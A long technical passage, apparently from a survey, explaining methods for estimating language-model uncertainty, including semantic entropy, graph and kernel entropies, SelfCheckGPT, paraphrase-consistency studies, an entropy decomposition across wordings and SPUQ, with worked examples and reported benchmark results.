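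Sequence probabilities contain information that counts lack, but they can also add noise. In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can give very different probabilities to two answers with the same meaning, and argue that summing such unstable numbers often works worse than using the probability of a single answer. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, using counts worked about as well as using probabilities.

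The number of clusters is an even simpler score, but it ignores their sizes. Ten answers that split 8–1–1 and ten that split 4–3–3 both form three clusters, but their entropies are 0.64 and 1.09. Kuhn and colleagues compared the two scores on the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, a 2022 model from Meta. On trivia questions, ten samples formed an average of 1.89 clusters when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and the number of clusters had 0.79. On questions about a passage, semantic entropy had 0.77 and the number of clusters had 0.66.

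Semantic entropy measures uncertainty across all the sampled answers, so in the treaty example it is 0.80 whether the user receives city A or city C. It can therefore be misleading when the user receives an answer other than the most common one.

### The 2024 *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy widely known with a study in *Nature*. They looked for confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D.

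The researchers tested six models from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The questions came from five sets:

- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions
- SQuAD, with general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia passages
- BioASQ, from the life sciences
- NQ-Open, with real queries to Google Search
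- SVAMP, which contains elementary maths problems

Each set contributed 400 test questions. Some questions came with passages, which the researchers left out because the models made too few errors when they had them. Each model answered every question in one sentence, ten times at a temperature of 1 and once at 0.1. GPT-4 judged whether the low-temperature answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer, and the researchers computed semantic entropy from the other ten.

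The study compared semantic entropy with three other scores. "Naive" entropy used the length-normalised probabilities of the answers without grouping them by meaning. P(True), the method from Kadavath and colleagues described earlier, used a prompt that included the sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. Embedding regression used a classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether an answer would be correct.

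| Score | Average AUROC over 30 pairs of model and question set |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. Grouping answers by meaning raised the score by about 0.1 over naive entropy. Embedding regression did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. P(True) improved with model size, and the researchers suggested it might become more competitive on very capable models.

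These figures measure how well each score detects all wrong answers, including those that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data or repeated failures of reasoning (see also University of Oxford, 2024).

### Measuring degrees of similarity

Grouping answers by meaning requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair means the same thing. Lin and colleagues argue that sameness is often a matter of degree. They give the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, to which "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. They therefore kept the entailment model's probabilities and built a graph in which each point is an answer and each line is weighted by the similarity of the two answers it connects.

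The weight $w_{ij}$ between answers $i$ and $j$ is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. Adding up an answer's weights gives its degree, $d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}$, which is high when the answer resembles many others. For $m$ answers, Lin and colleagues use the degrees to define a confidence score for each answer and an uncertainty score for the question:

$$C_{\mathrm{Deg}}(i)=\frac{d_i}{m}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{Deg}}=1-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

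If every similarity is either 0 or 1, $C_{\mathrm{Deg}}$ is the agreement rate, and $U_{\mathrm{Deg}}$ is the chance that two answers picked at random, with repeats allowed, differ in meaning.

Another of their scores is a continuous version of the number of clusters. Let $W$ be the table of weights and $D$ the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, numbers that summarise the structure of a matrix, of the graph Laplacian $L$:

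$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{EigV}}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k)$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. If every similarity is 0 or 1, $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$ is therefore the number of clusters. Intermediate similarities give values in between. Two answers with similarity $s$ to each other and 1 to themselves score $2/(1+s)$, which is 2 for unrelated answers, 1.33 for a similarity of 0.5 and 1 for identical meanings. Another measure, eccentricity, uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to place each answer at a point in space and measures its distance from the average point.

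Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, bring the same idea to semantic entropy. Semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method represents the answers by a kernel $K$, a matrix of similarities with no negative eigenvalues, scaled so that its diagonal entries sum to 1. The score is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

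$$\mathrm{KLE}(x)=-\operatorname{Tr}[K\log K]=-\sum_{i}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of $K$. If the answers all have similar meanings, one eigenvalue dominates and the entropy is low. Many unrelated answers produce several sizeable eigenvalues and a high entropy.

For example, if the three answers "apple", "granny smith" and "house" have no similarity to one another, the eigenvalues are all one third and the entropy is 1.10. If "apple" and "granny smith" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues become 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the entropy falls to 0.85. If those two answers counted as identical, the entropy would be 0.64, the same as the semantic entropy when two of three answers share a meaning. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their score includes semantic entropy as a special case.

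In practice, the kernel usually comes from the graph of similarities rather than from the similarities directly. One choice is the heat kernel, $e^{-t(D-W)}$, which treats similarity like heat spreading along the graph's edges for a time $t$. Two answers can then count as related because both resemble a third. The user has to choose $t$, and if it is too large, the entropy falls close to zero even when the graph has few connections.

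The treaty example shows how these scores differ from cluster counts. In the first case, the three cities are unrelated. In the second, every answer naming A has a similarity of 0.5 to every answer naming B, perhaps because B is a district of A. The table uses the similarity matrix divided by ten as the kernel.

| Score | All cities unrelated | A and B half similar |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 3 | 3 |
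| Semantic entropy, from counts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$ | 3 | 2.24 |
| $U_{\mathrm{Deg}}$ | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The lower values make sense if B is a district of A. They would be misleading if A and B were neighbouring cities, because the treaty could have been signed in at most one of them. Nikitin and colleagues allow similarity to include looser kinds of relatedness, even between opposites. In one of their examples, a model gets credit for answering with "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace" because the two names are closely related, but when a question has only one right answer, closely related answers can still be wrong.

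Lin and colleagues found that their graph scores performed similarly, and that it mattered more whether similarity was measured by entailment, lack of contradiction or shared words. In one example, a model gave ten answers to a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating, including "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and the unfinished phrase "because they were". Few of the ten answers contradict one another, so a score based on lack of contradiction showed low uncertainty. A score based on entailment correctly showed high uncertainty.

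They also found that scores for a specific answer, such as $C_{\mathrm{Deg}}$, were better than scores for the whole question at predicting whether that answer was correct. Vashurin and colleagues similarly found that averaging the dissimilarity between the chosen answer and the samples worked better than averaging over all pairs of samples. Their final score multiplies this average by an uncertainty measure computed from the chosen answer's token probabilities.

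*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic entropy, the Laplacian scores and kernel entropy can all use the same table of entailment probabilities. Once a program has that table for one score, it can calculate the others with little extra computation and combine them, so users don't have to choose a single formula.

### Nested answers

Averaging the two directions of entailment discards information about which answer is more specific. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) keeps this information by drawing an arrow from each answer to those it entails. The resulting matrix is not symmetric, so the method uses a different Laplacian, based on a random walk along the arrows.

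Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, use the arrows to decide which answers support each other. Their method first forms clusters by two-way entailment and then finds the roots, the clusters that no other cluster entails. These are the most specific answers. Each root receives its own share of the samples plus the shares of all the more general answers it entails. The method rescales the totals to sum to 1 and computes their entropy, which the researchers call implication graph entropy, or IGE. The final score, logical graph uncertainty, also takes account of contradictions:

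$$\mathrm{LGU}=(1+\mathrm{InS})\times\mathrm{IGE}$$

where $\mathrm{InS}$ is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other.

In the BSkyB example, "1 October 1998" is the only root. It adds the share of "1998" to its own, so the score is zero, while semantic entropy is 0.64. The method can also give a higher score than semantic entropy. If four of ten samples give "the early twentieth century", three give 1926 and three give 1929, semantic entropy is 1.09. The two years are the roots, and both entail the general answer, so each has a total of 0.7, which is rescaled to 0.5. The IGE is 0.69, and because the years contradict each other, it is doubled to give a final score of 1.39.

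Giving all the support to the most specific answer can understate the uncertainty. If nine sampled answers are "the 1920s" and one is "1926", then 1926 is the only root and the uncertainty is zero. That score is reasonable if the user needs only the decade, but badly misleading if the answer being scored is 1926, because nine of the ten samples don't specify a year.

Nested answers appear to be common. Across eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Dong and colleagues found them among the samples for an average of 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions. An entailment model supplied the labels, so these rates include its mistakes. The method's largest gain over semantic entropy was 0.07 in AUROC, and gains tended to be larger where nested answers were more common. The method adds nothing when no answer entails or contradicts another.

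### Long answers

A biography or a medical summary contains many statements, and two samples can agree on some of them and disagree on others. Two-way entailment between whole texts would almost always fail, because one extra detail in either text breaks it. The alternative is to check the answer in smaller parts.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check each sentence of one answer against other samples for the same prompt. For a sentence $r_i$ and samples $S^1,\dots,S^N$, the version with an entailment model computes

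$$S_{\mathrm{NLI}}(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n)$$

A score near 0 means the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means they contradict it. Another version prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the score is the average. If the reply is "yes" for 15 of 20 samples and "no" for the other five, the score is 0.25.

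Unlike a cluster count, this score shows which sentence is doubtful. The samples don't need to agree on everything or cover the same facts in the same order. But a sample can leave out a true fact, and the version that checks for support then counts the omission against the sentence. The entailment version drops the "neutral" label and weighs only entailment against contradiction, so a sample that doesn't mention the fact still raises or lowers the score.

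To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, most of them about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found 27% of the sentences fully accurate. They generated each main passage at a temperature of zero and its 20 comparison samples at a temperature of 1. They measured how well each score detected inaccurate sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random scores would get 73 out of 100. The score from asking a language model reached 93.4, the one from the entailment model 92.5, and the best one from GPT-3's own token probabilities 87.5.

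The entailment version needs much less computation. With 20 samples and an average of eight sentences per passage, asking a language model takes 160 requests per passage. A very simple version, which finds the word in each sentence that is rarest among the samples, still reached 85.6. *LUQ* (2024) adapts the idea to measure uncertainty about the prompt as a whole by averaging entailment over pairs of long responses instead of checking only one of them.

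Sentences can still be too large a unit. "She was born in Leeds and studied chemistry" may be right about the city and wrong about the field of study. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long answers into single factual claims. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, because one sample might continue with the person's family and the next with their profession, whether or not the model knows the facts.

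One method checks each claim in a text by turning it into questions. A language model first lists the claims, then writes six questions that each claim could answer, such as "What subject did she study?" The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The program computes semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averages the result over the six questions. A high average suggests that the claim is a confabulation. The method requires 18 new answers per claim, plus the requests to list the claims and write the questions.

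The researchers used a looser test of sameness here, in which two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" and "1 October 1998" can share a cluster. The program also assigned the maximum uncertainty if more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "not available". Otherwise, several identical refusals would form one cluster and look like strong agreement.

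Farquhar and colleagues tried this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True). But when the researchers discarded more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most doubtful, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest. Most of the procedure's errors came from the questions, which sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim.

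Newer methods are designed to avoid sampling extra answers. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) scores claims with a kernel entropy over the tokens the model could have written, taking into account how the tokens' meanings relate. It requires the model's token probabilities, so users of most black-box models still have to sample.

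## Rewording a question without changing its meaning

The scores described so far compare several answers to one wording of a question. They can also compare answers across a paraphrase set, which is a question and rewordings that ask for exactly the same information. For example, a user can collect one answer to each of ten wordings of "In what year did the bridge open?", instead of drawing ten samples for one wording, and compute the agreement rate or semantic entropy as before. Many studies take the greedy answer to each wording, which removes the randomness of sampling, so any disagreement comes from the wording.

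Researchers first measured agreement across paraphrases to study what models know. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. A consistent model should complete "*Homeland* premiered on ..." and "*Homeland* originally aired on ..." with the same television network. The paper's collection, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born. Experts selected or wrote the patterns, and two more experts checked them all.

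For each fact, Elazar and colleagues compared the answers to every pair of patterns. BERT-large gave the same answer for 61% of pairs, even though it could choose only from a fixed list for each relation. The rate was 65% for facts it got right with at least one pattern and 48% for facts it never got right. Agreement was therefore only a weak sign that the model knew a fact. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation would be perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time.

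### Self-detection, an early full procedure

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, used paraphrase sets to detect wrong answers. They called their method self-detection because the model under test also writes the rewordings and compares the answers. For questions with free-form answers, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model to paraphrase the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
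2. Ask the model whether each rewording means the same as the original, and discard those that don't.
3. Collect the greedy answer to each remaining wording.
4. Ask the model whether pairs of answers are the same or contradictory, and group matching answers into clusters.
5. Compute the share of the other answers that match the answer to the original question, and the entropy over the clusters.

When a model's token probabilities were available, the researchers also used the probability of the question's text as a feature, reasoning that models handle unusual wordings less well. A classifier trained on questions with known answers then combined these features into one score.

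Free rewording is risky in mathematics, where a small change to a number or condition changes the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed only people's names in arithmetic problems, and only the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. In hand checks, the meaning stayed the same in 100% of the reordered questions, 99% of those with new names and 93% to 95% of the free rewordings, depending on the model. But changing only names or order tests less. Reordering options mainly shows whether the model favours a position in the list, and a new name shows whether an irrelevant detail affects the result. For example, ChatGPT calculated the weekly takings of "Tom's restaurant" as $240 and those of "Kanan's restaurant", with identical figures, as $108, when the correct answer for both was $180.

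The experiments tested four models from 2023 (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B) on six question sets. Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without the question-probability feature, self-detection scored higher than agreement among ten ordinary samples in 16 of 24 comparisons. With GPT-4, self-detection scored 36.8 on GSM8K and sample agreement scored 22.4, but on SVAMP self-detection scored 24.8 and sample agreement 26.0. With Llama 2, self-detection scored lower on five of the six sets.

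Part of the advantage may have come from the classifier and its extra features. When the researchers also gave ordinary sampling the question-probability feature, full self-detection led by between 0.2 and 7 points on Vicuna, but ordinary sampling did better on four of six sets on Llama 2. These results show that rewording could detect errors in 2023, but not that it was always better than repetition. Two later methods, SPUQ and "Just rephrase it!", also compute confidence from answers to reworded questions.

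### How a rewording can change the question

The main technical problem is meaning drift, in which rewording slightly changes the question's meaning. Suppose a model rewords "In what year did the bridge open?" as "In which year did builders finish the bridge?" If the builders finished in 1931 and the bridge opened in 1932, a model that answers both questions correctly will give two different years. This lowers the agreement rate even when the model has little uncertainty about either date. Drift can also raise agreement if the rewording includes a hint. For example, "In what year of the early 1930s did the bridge open?" makes 1932 easier to guess.

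A change in meaning is easy to miss when the rewording looks mechanical. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing "8 days" with "72 hours", which looks like a unit conversion, but eight days are 192 hours.

Their own filter checks whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the rewording alone. This is a weaker requirement than having both questions ask for the same information. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is home to the Louvre?" have the same answer, but a model could answer one correctly and not the other. Such changes may be acceptable in a test of benchmark scores, but they should not be used to compute a confidence score for one particular question.

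Even the weaker requirement is hard to check. In one example from the study, a problem gives the thicknesses of four books, which add up to 188 mm. A rewording breaks it into smaller questions, such as "What is the thickness of the third book?", and the model Phi-4 replies that there is not enough information. The study counts this as a failure caused by wording. But the printed rewording, which has some text cut, contains none of the measurements, so Phi-4's reply was correct if the full version also left them out.

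It is sometimes unclear whether a rewording has changed a question's meaning. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same biological data and two nearly equivalent prompts asking them to prioritise genes. Repeating either prompt gave stable results, but the results differed between the two prompts. The prompts had slightly different emphasis, so the models may have reacted to the wording, followed a slightly different instruction, or both. Meaning is especially likely to change when a question is ambiguous, because the rewording may keep only one of its readings, or when it concerns values, because a near-synonym can imply a different judgement.

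A model can change its answer when a question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. In an example from *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a model's later layers increasingly favoured the correct answer for the original question but shifted towards the wrong one for an equivalent rewording. Discarding every rewording that changes the answer would remove the variation that the method is meant to measure. The check for equivalent meaning therefore has to compare the questions without looking at the model's answers.

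Rewordings can also be too similar. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 rewordings, two for each of 200 questions. A comparison of the numbers in each question showed little drift. However, the two rewordings were identical for 138 questions, and six rewordings broke off mid-sentence. Duplicates inflate agreement because the greedy answers to two identical prompts should match however uncertain the model is.

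### Filtering the rewordings

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used three automatic filters and a human check. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings, following a hint such as "change the sentence structure" or "use a formal tone". The researchers then measured how many words each rewording shared with the original:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{number of shared words}}{\text{number of words in the shorter question}}$$

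The overlap filter keeps only rewordings with an overlap below 0.8. "In what year did the bridge first open?" contains all seven words of the original bridge question, so its overlap is 1 and the filter removes it. "In which year did builders finish the bridge?" shares five of the seven, for an overlap of 0.71, and passes. The filter ensures varied wording, but it can discard a harmless rewording and keep one whose meaning has changed. The next two filters have to catch those changes in meaning.

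The second filter is a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the two questions are interchangeable, with the same assumptions and no added or missing constraints. Since the same model wrote the rewordings, it may overlook its own mistakes. Model judges are also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that a judge's verdicts agreed less when its instructions were reworded than when the same instructions were repeated. Across 19 model judges rating coherence, this additional drop in agreement averaged 0.18 on the study's scale.

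The third filter is two-way entailment, the test that Kuhn and colleagues used to group answers. A rewording passes if an entailment model gives it and the original question a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. This should catch rewordings that add a detail, such as "In what year did the bridge open to lorries?" The test is less natural for questions than for answers, because a question cannot be true or false.

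Finally, five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic filters on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder maths problems), 96.9% from SimpleQA (factual questions) and 98.0% from TruthfulQA (factual questions that target common misconceptions).

These rates are high for single rewordings, but a whole set is more likely to contain an error. GSM8K problems averaged 8.4 rewordings each. If 7.6% of rewordings changed the question's meaning, independently of one another, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one bad rewording. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on questions that are hard to reword. One bad rewording in eight hardly affects an average, but it can make a set fail a test that requires every answer to agree.

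Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. They then compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the set. The share of problems where these results differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share stayed near 13%. The overall pattern held, as the researchers say, but faulty rewordings may account for a third to a half of the small instability measured in the stronger models.

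### How often the answers change

The main experiment covered four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and nine open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All 13 are well behind the current frontier. Each model answered every wording once, without random sampling. Language models graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a program checked the maths answers.

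Average accuracy on the original wording and on the full set usually differed by no more than about 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. The grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade for up to 23.3% of questions, and up to 47.6% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades. The table shows percentages for GPT-4.1 and two of the least stable small models.

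| Model and question set | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original grade differs from most common grade | Sets with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
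| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 58.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change, because gains offset losses. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original questions correctly. When its answers were decided by majority vote over the wordings, it no longer answered 5.8% of those questions correctly, but it did answer 13.5% of the rest correctly. The losses lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and the gains raised it by 3.2, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, although 7.6% of all questions changed between correct and not correct.

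Conflicting grades are an imperfect measure of conflicting answers. On SimpleQA, 47.2% of Qwen3 1.7B's sets had conflicting grades, but the model answered at least one wording correctly for only 2.4% of questions. Nearly all of these conflicts were therefore between a wrong answer and no answer. Grades can also hide disagreement, because two different wrong answers get the same grade. On GSM8K, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a problem received different grades from Qwen3 0.6B was 0.23, but the chance that they received different numbers was 0.42. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.08 and 0.10. Comparing numbers is closer to what a confidence score uses, since a user without an answer key has no grades.

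Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording with the share it answers correctly in every wording. GPT-4.1 scored 85.7% and 58.5% on TruthfulQA, and 49.2% and 25.0% on SimpleQA. They interpret the gap as knowledge the model has but cannot reliably retrieve, arguing that a free-form answer is unlikely to be right by luck.

Part of this gap depends on the number of wordings. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would get all nine right only 39% of the time, so results from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. The study's tables also give conflicting figures for the share of GSM8K maths questions that GPT-4.1 got right in every wording, 70.0% and 87.2%.

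Larger models were generally more stable, and reasoning before answering improved stability on average, but not on every task. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of questions where Qwen3 32B's original grade differed from its most common grade from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. This is likely because reasoning can correct a calculation but cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

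Multiple-choice tests give similar results. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six question sets, keeping the answer options in the same order. On average, models gave more than one answer across six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Nobody checked the rewordings by hand, so some of the disagreement may come from changes in meaning. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent, while among larger models accuracy and consistency rose together.

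Thakur and colleagues report far larger effects. Across eight open models and three question sets, the share of problems solved in at least one wording exceeded the share solved in every wording by an average of 74.7 percentage points. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% in every wording. Each problem had about 20 rewordings on average, some of which recast it as computer code or as a story about a chef or a detective. Only models checked that the answer stayed the same. More wordings and looser changes both widen the gap. But changes in meaning can't explain all the errors, since changing only the whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones.

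The same study gives some guidance on how many rewordings to use. Across the full set of rewordings, answers to 67.2% of problems changed between right and wrong at least once. One randomly chosen rewording revealed 30% of these unstable problems, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%.

### Wording and order

Rewording does not always have much effect. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gave two small OpenAI models 24 scenarios in which the prompt supplied evidence about which of several states was true. Dixon compared the probabilities of fixed phrases that represented each state, rather than written answers. A result counted as stable if the probabilities stayed within a preset margin.

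| Change to the prompt | Stable results, GPT-4.1 mini | Stable results, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same information | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Each scenario ran twice, so every percentage comes from 48 comparisons. Removing evidence made the models' estimates clearly worse, so the estimates did depend on the prompt. Order may matter because these models process text from left to right, so they can use the definitions to interpret each piece of evidence only when the definitions come first. Thakur and colleagues also found that reordering paragraphs reduced the number of correct answers more than replacing names and other terms did.

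Dixon's result conflicts less with that of Faghih and colleagues than the headline figures suggest. Both studies tested GPT-4.1 mini. In Faghih and colleagues' larger study, the model's grade on the original wording matched its most common grade across wordings for 97% of GSM8K problems and 89% of TruthfulQA questions, close to Dixon's 93.8%. The most unstable results came from much smaller models. The larger study also used many wordings per question, which gave each model more chances to change its answer, and some of its rewordings changed the order of clauses as well as the words.

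The tasks differ too. In Dixon's scenarios, the model has to weigh evidence in the prompt, whereas SimpleQA tests whether it can recall a fact from training, which may depend on the wording. Maths problems also contain the information needed to solve them, and GPT-4.1 was more stable on them than on SimpleQA. But it was also far more accurate on them, so the difference in stability could be due to the type of task, its difficulty, or both.

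Measured stability also depends on the method. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of 1932 from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises that of 1934 from 0.49 to 0.51. A study of greedy answers would record a complete change, from 1932 to 1934, but a study that compares probabilities, as Dixon's does, would record almost none.

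## What rewording shows that repetition does not

Drawing several samples for each wording can distinguish a slight shift in a model's probabilities from a complete reversal, which comparing greedy answers cannot do. The entropy of all the answers together then splits into a part from variation within each wording and a part from differences between wordings.

### Splitting the entropy

Suppose a question has $K$ wordings, and the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_k(a)$ under wording $k$. Someone who picks a wording at random and draws one sample gets answer $a$ with the average probability $\bar p(a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(a)$. The total uncertainty is the entropy of this average:

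$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_a \bar p(a)\log\bar p(a)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_a p_k(a)\log\bar p(a)$$

The second form writes out the first $\bar p(a)$ as an average and leaves the one inside the logarithm alone. Replacing $\log \bar p(a)$ with $\log p_k(a)-\log\frac{p_k(a)}{\bar p(a)}$ then gives

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{within wordings}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_a p_k(a)\log\frac{p_k(a)}{\bar p(a)}}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

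The first term is the average entropy of the answers to a single wording. The second is the average divergence of each wording's answer distribution from the overall distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every wording produces the same distribution. This second term is the mutual information between wording and answer, which measures how much knowing the wording helps to predict the answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took the formula from work on Bayesian neural networks, where the average is over possible parameter settings, and applied it to wordings.

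The table shows the split for a yes-or-no question with four wordings, in nats.

| Chance of "yes" under the four wordings | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

In the first row, repeating any one wording gives the same answer every time, so the agreement rate stays at 1 however many samples the user takes. In the second row, repeating one wording reveals all the uncertainty, and rewording adds nothing. A user who collects only one answer per wording can estimate the total uncertainty, but needs several answers per wording to tell the two rows apart.

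Taking only a few samples per wording also distorts the split. In the second row, with two samples for each of the four wordings, a wording's two samples match half the time, so the estimated entropy within a wording averages 0.35 instead of 0.69. The entropy of all eight samples averages 0.63. The remaining 0.28 appears to come from differences between wordings, although there are none.

Cox and colleagues measured spread by the variance of the answers' embeddings rather than by entropy, but the same problem arises. Even if wording had no effect on a model's answers, differences between wordings should account for about 1/n of the variance, where n is the number of samples per wording. With six wordings and two samples each, the share for Llama 2 Chat on trivia questions was 53.5%, barely above the 50% expected from noise. With two wordings and six samples each, it was 38.0% against an expected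 16.7%, which is much better evidence that wording matters.

The researchers also tested how best to divide twelve requests between rewording and repetition. On trivia questions with GPT-3.5, twelve samples of one wording gave an AUROC of 0.835, and three samples of each of four wordings gave 0.874. For the base version of Llama 2, spreading the requests across several wordings made almost no difference.

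### SPUQ

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, combined rewording with sampling in a method for black-box models. The name stands for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", and a perturbation is a small change to the input. The method has three steps:

1. **Perturb.** Make $k$ altered versions of the input. The alteration can be a paraphrase, a meaningless addition such as an extra question mark, or a change to the system message, the general instruction that precedes the user's question. The temperature can change too.
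2. **Answer.** Ask the model for one answer to the original input and one to each altered version.
3. **Aggregate.** Compare the original answer $y_0$ with each of the others, and give more weight to the prompts that are most similar to the original prompt $x_0$:

$$c=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0,x_i)\,s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0,x_i)}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two texts are. The weights limit the effect of a paraphrase that strays from the original meaning. If all the weights are equal and $s(y_0,y_i)$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the agreement rate among the altered versions. The third step can instead average the model's confidence in each answer, taken from either its token probabilities or its stated confidence.

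One of the test questions was "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is older, so the answer is yes. GPT-3 answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, so repeated sampling would mostly have returned the same answer. Two of four paraphrases also produced "No" (97% and 95%), but the other two produced "Yes" (83% and 94%). SPUQ therefore gave the original answer a score of 0.50.

If the rest of the probability in each case goes to the opposite answer, these figures give a total entropy of 0.67, of which 0.26 lies within wordings and 0.41 between them. GPT-3 was fairly sure of its answer to each wording, but the answer changed with the wording.

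Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4, on four sets of questions. SPUQ reduced expected calibration error by about 50% on average compared with the other methods, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and question set. On a summarisation task, GPT-3's error was 0.393 with ordinary sampling and 0.214 with SPUQ, while ChatGPT's was 0.406 and 0.209. Using more than about five altered versions added little further benefit.

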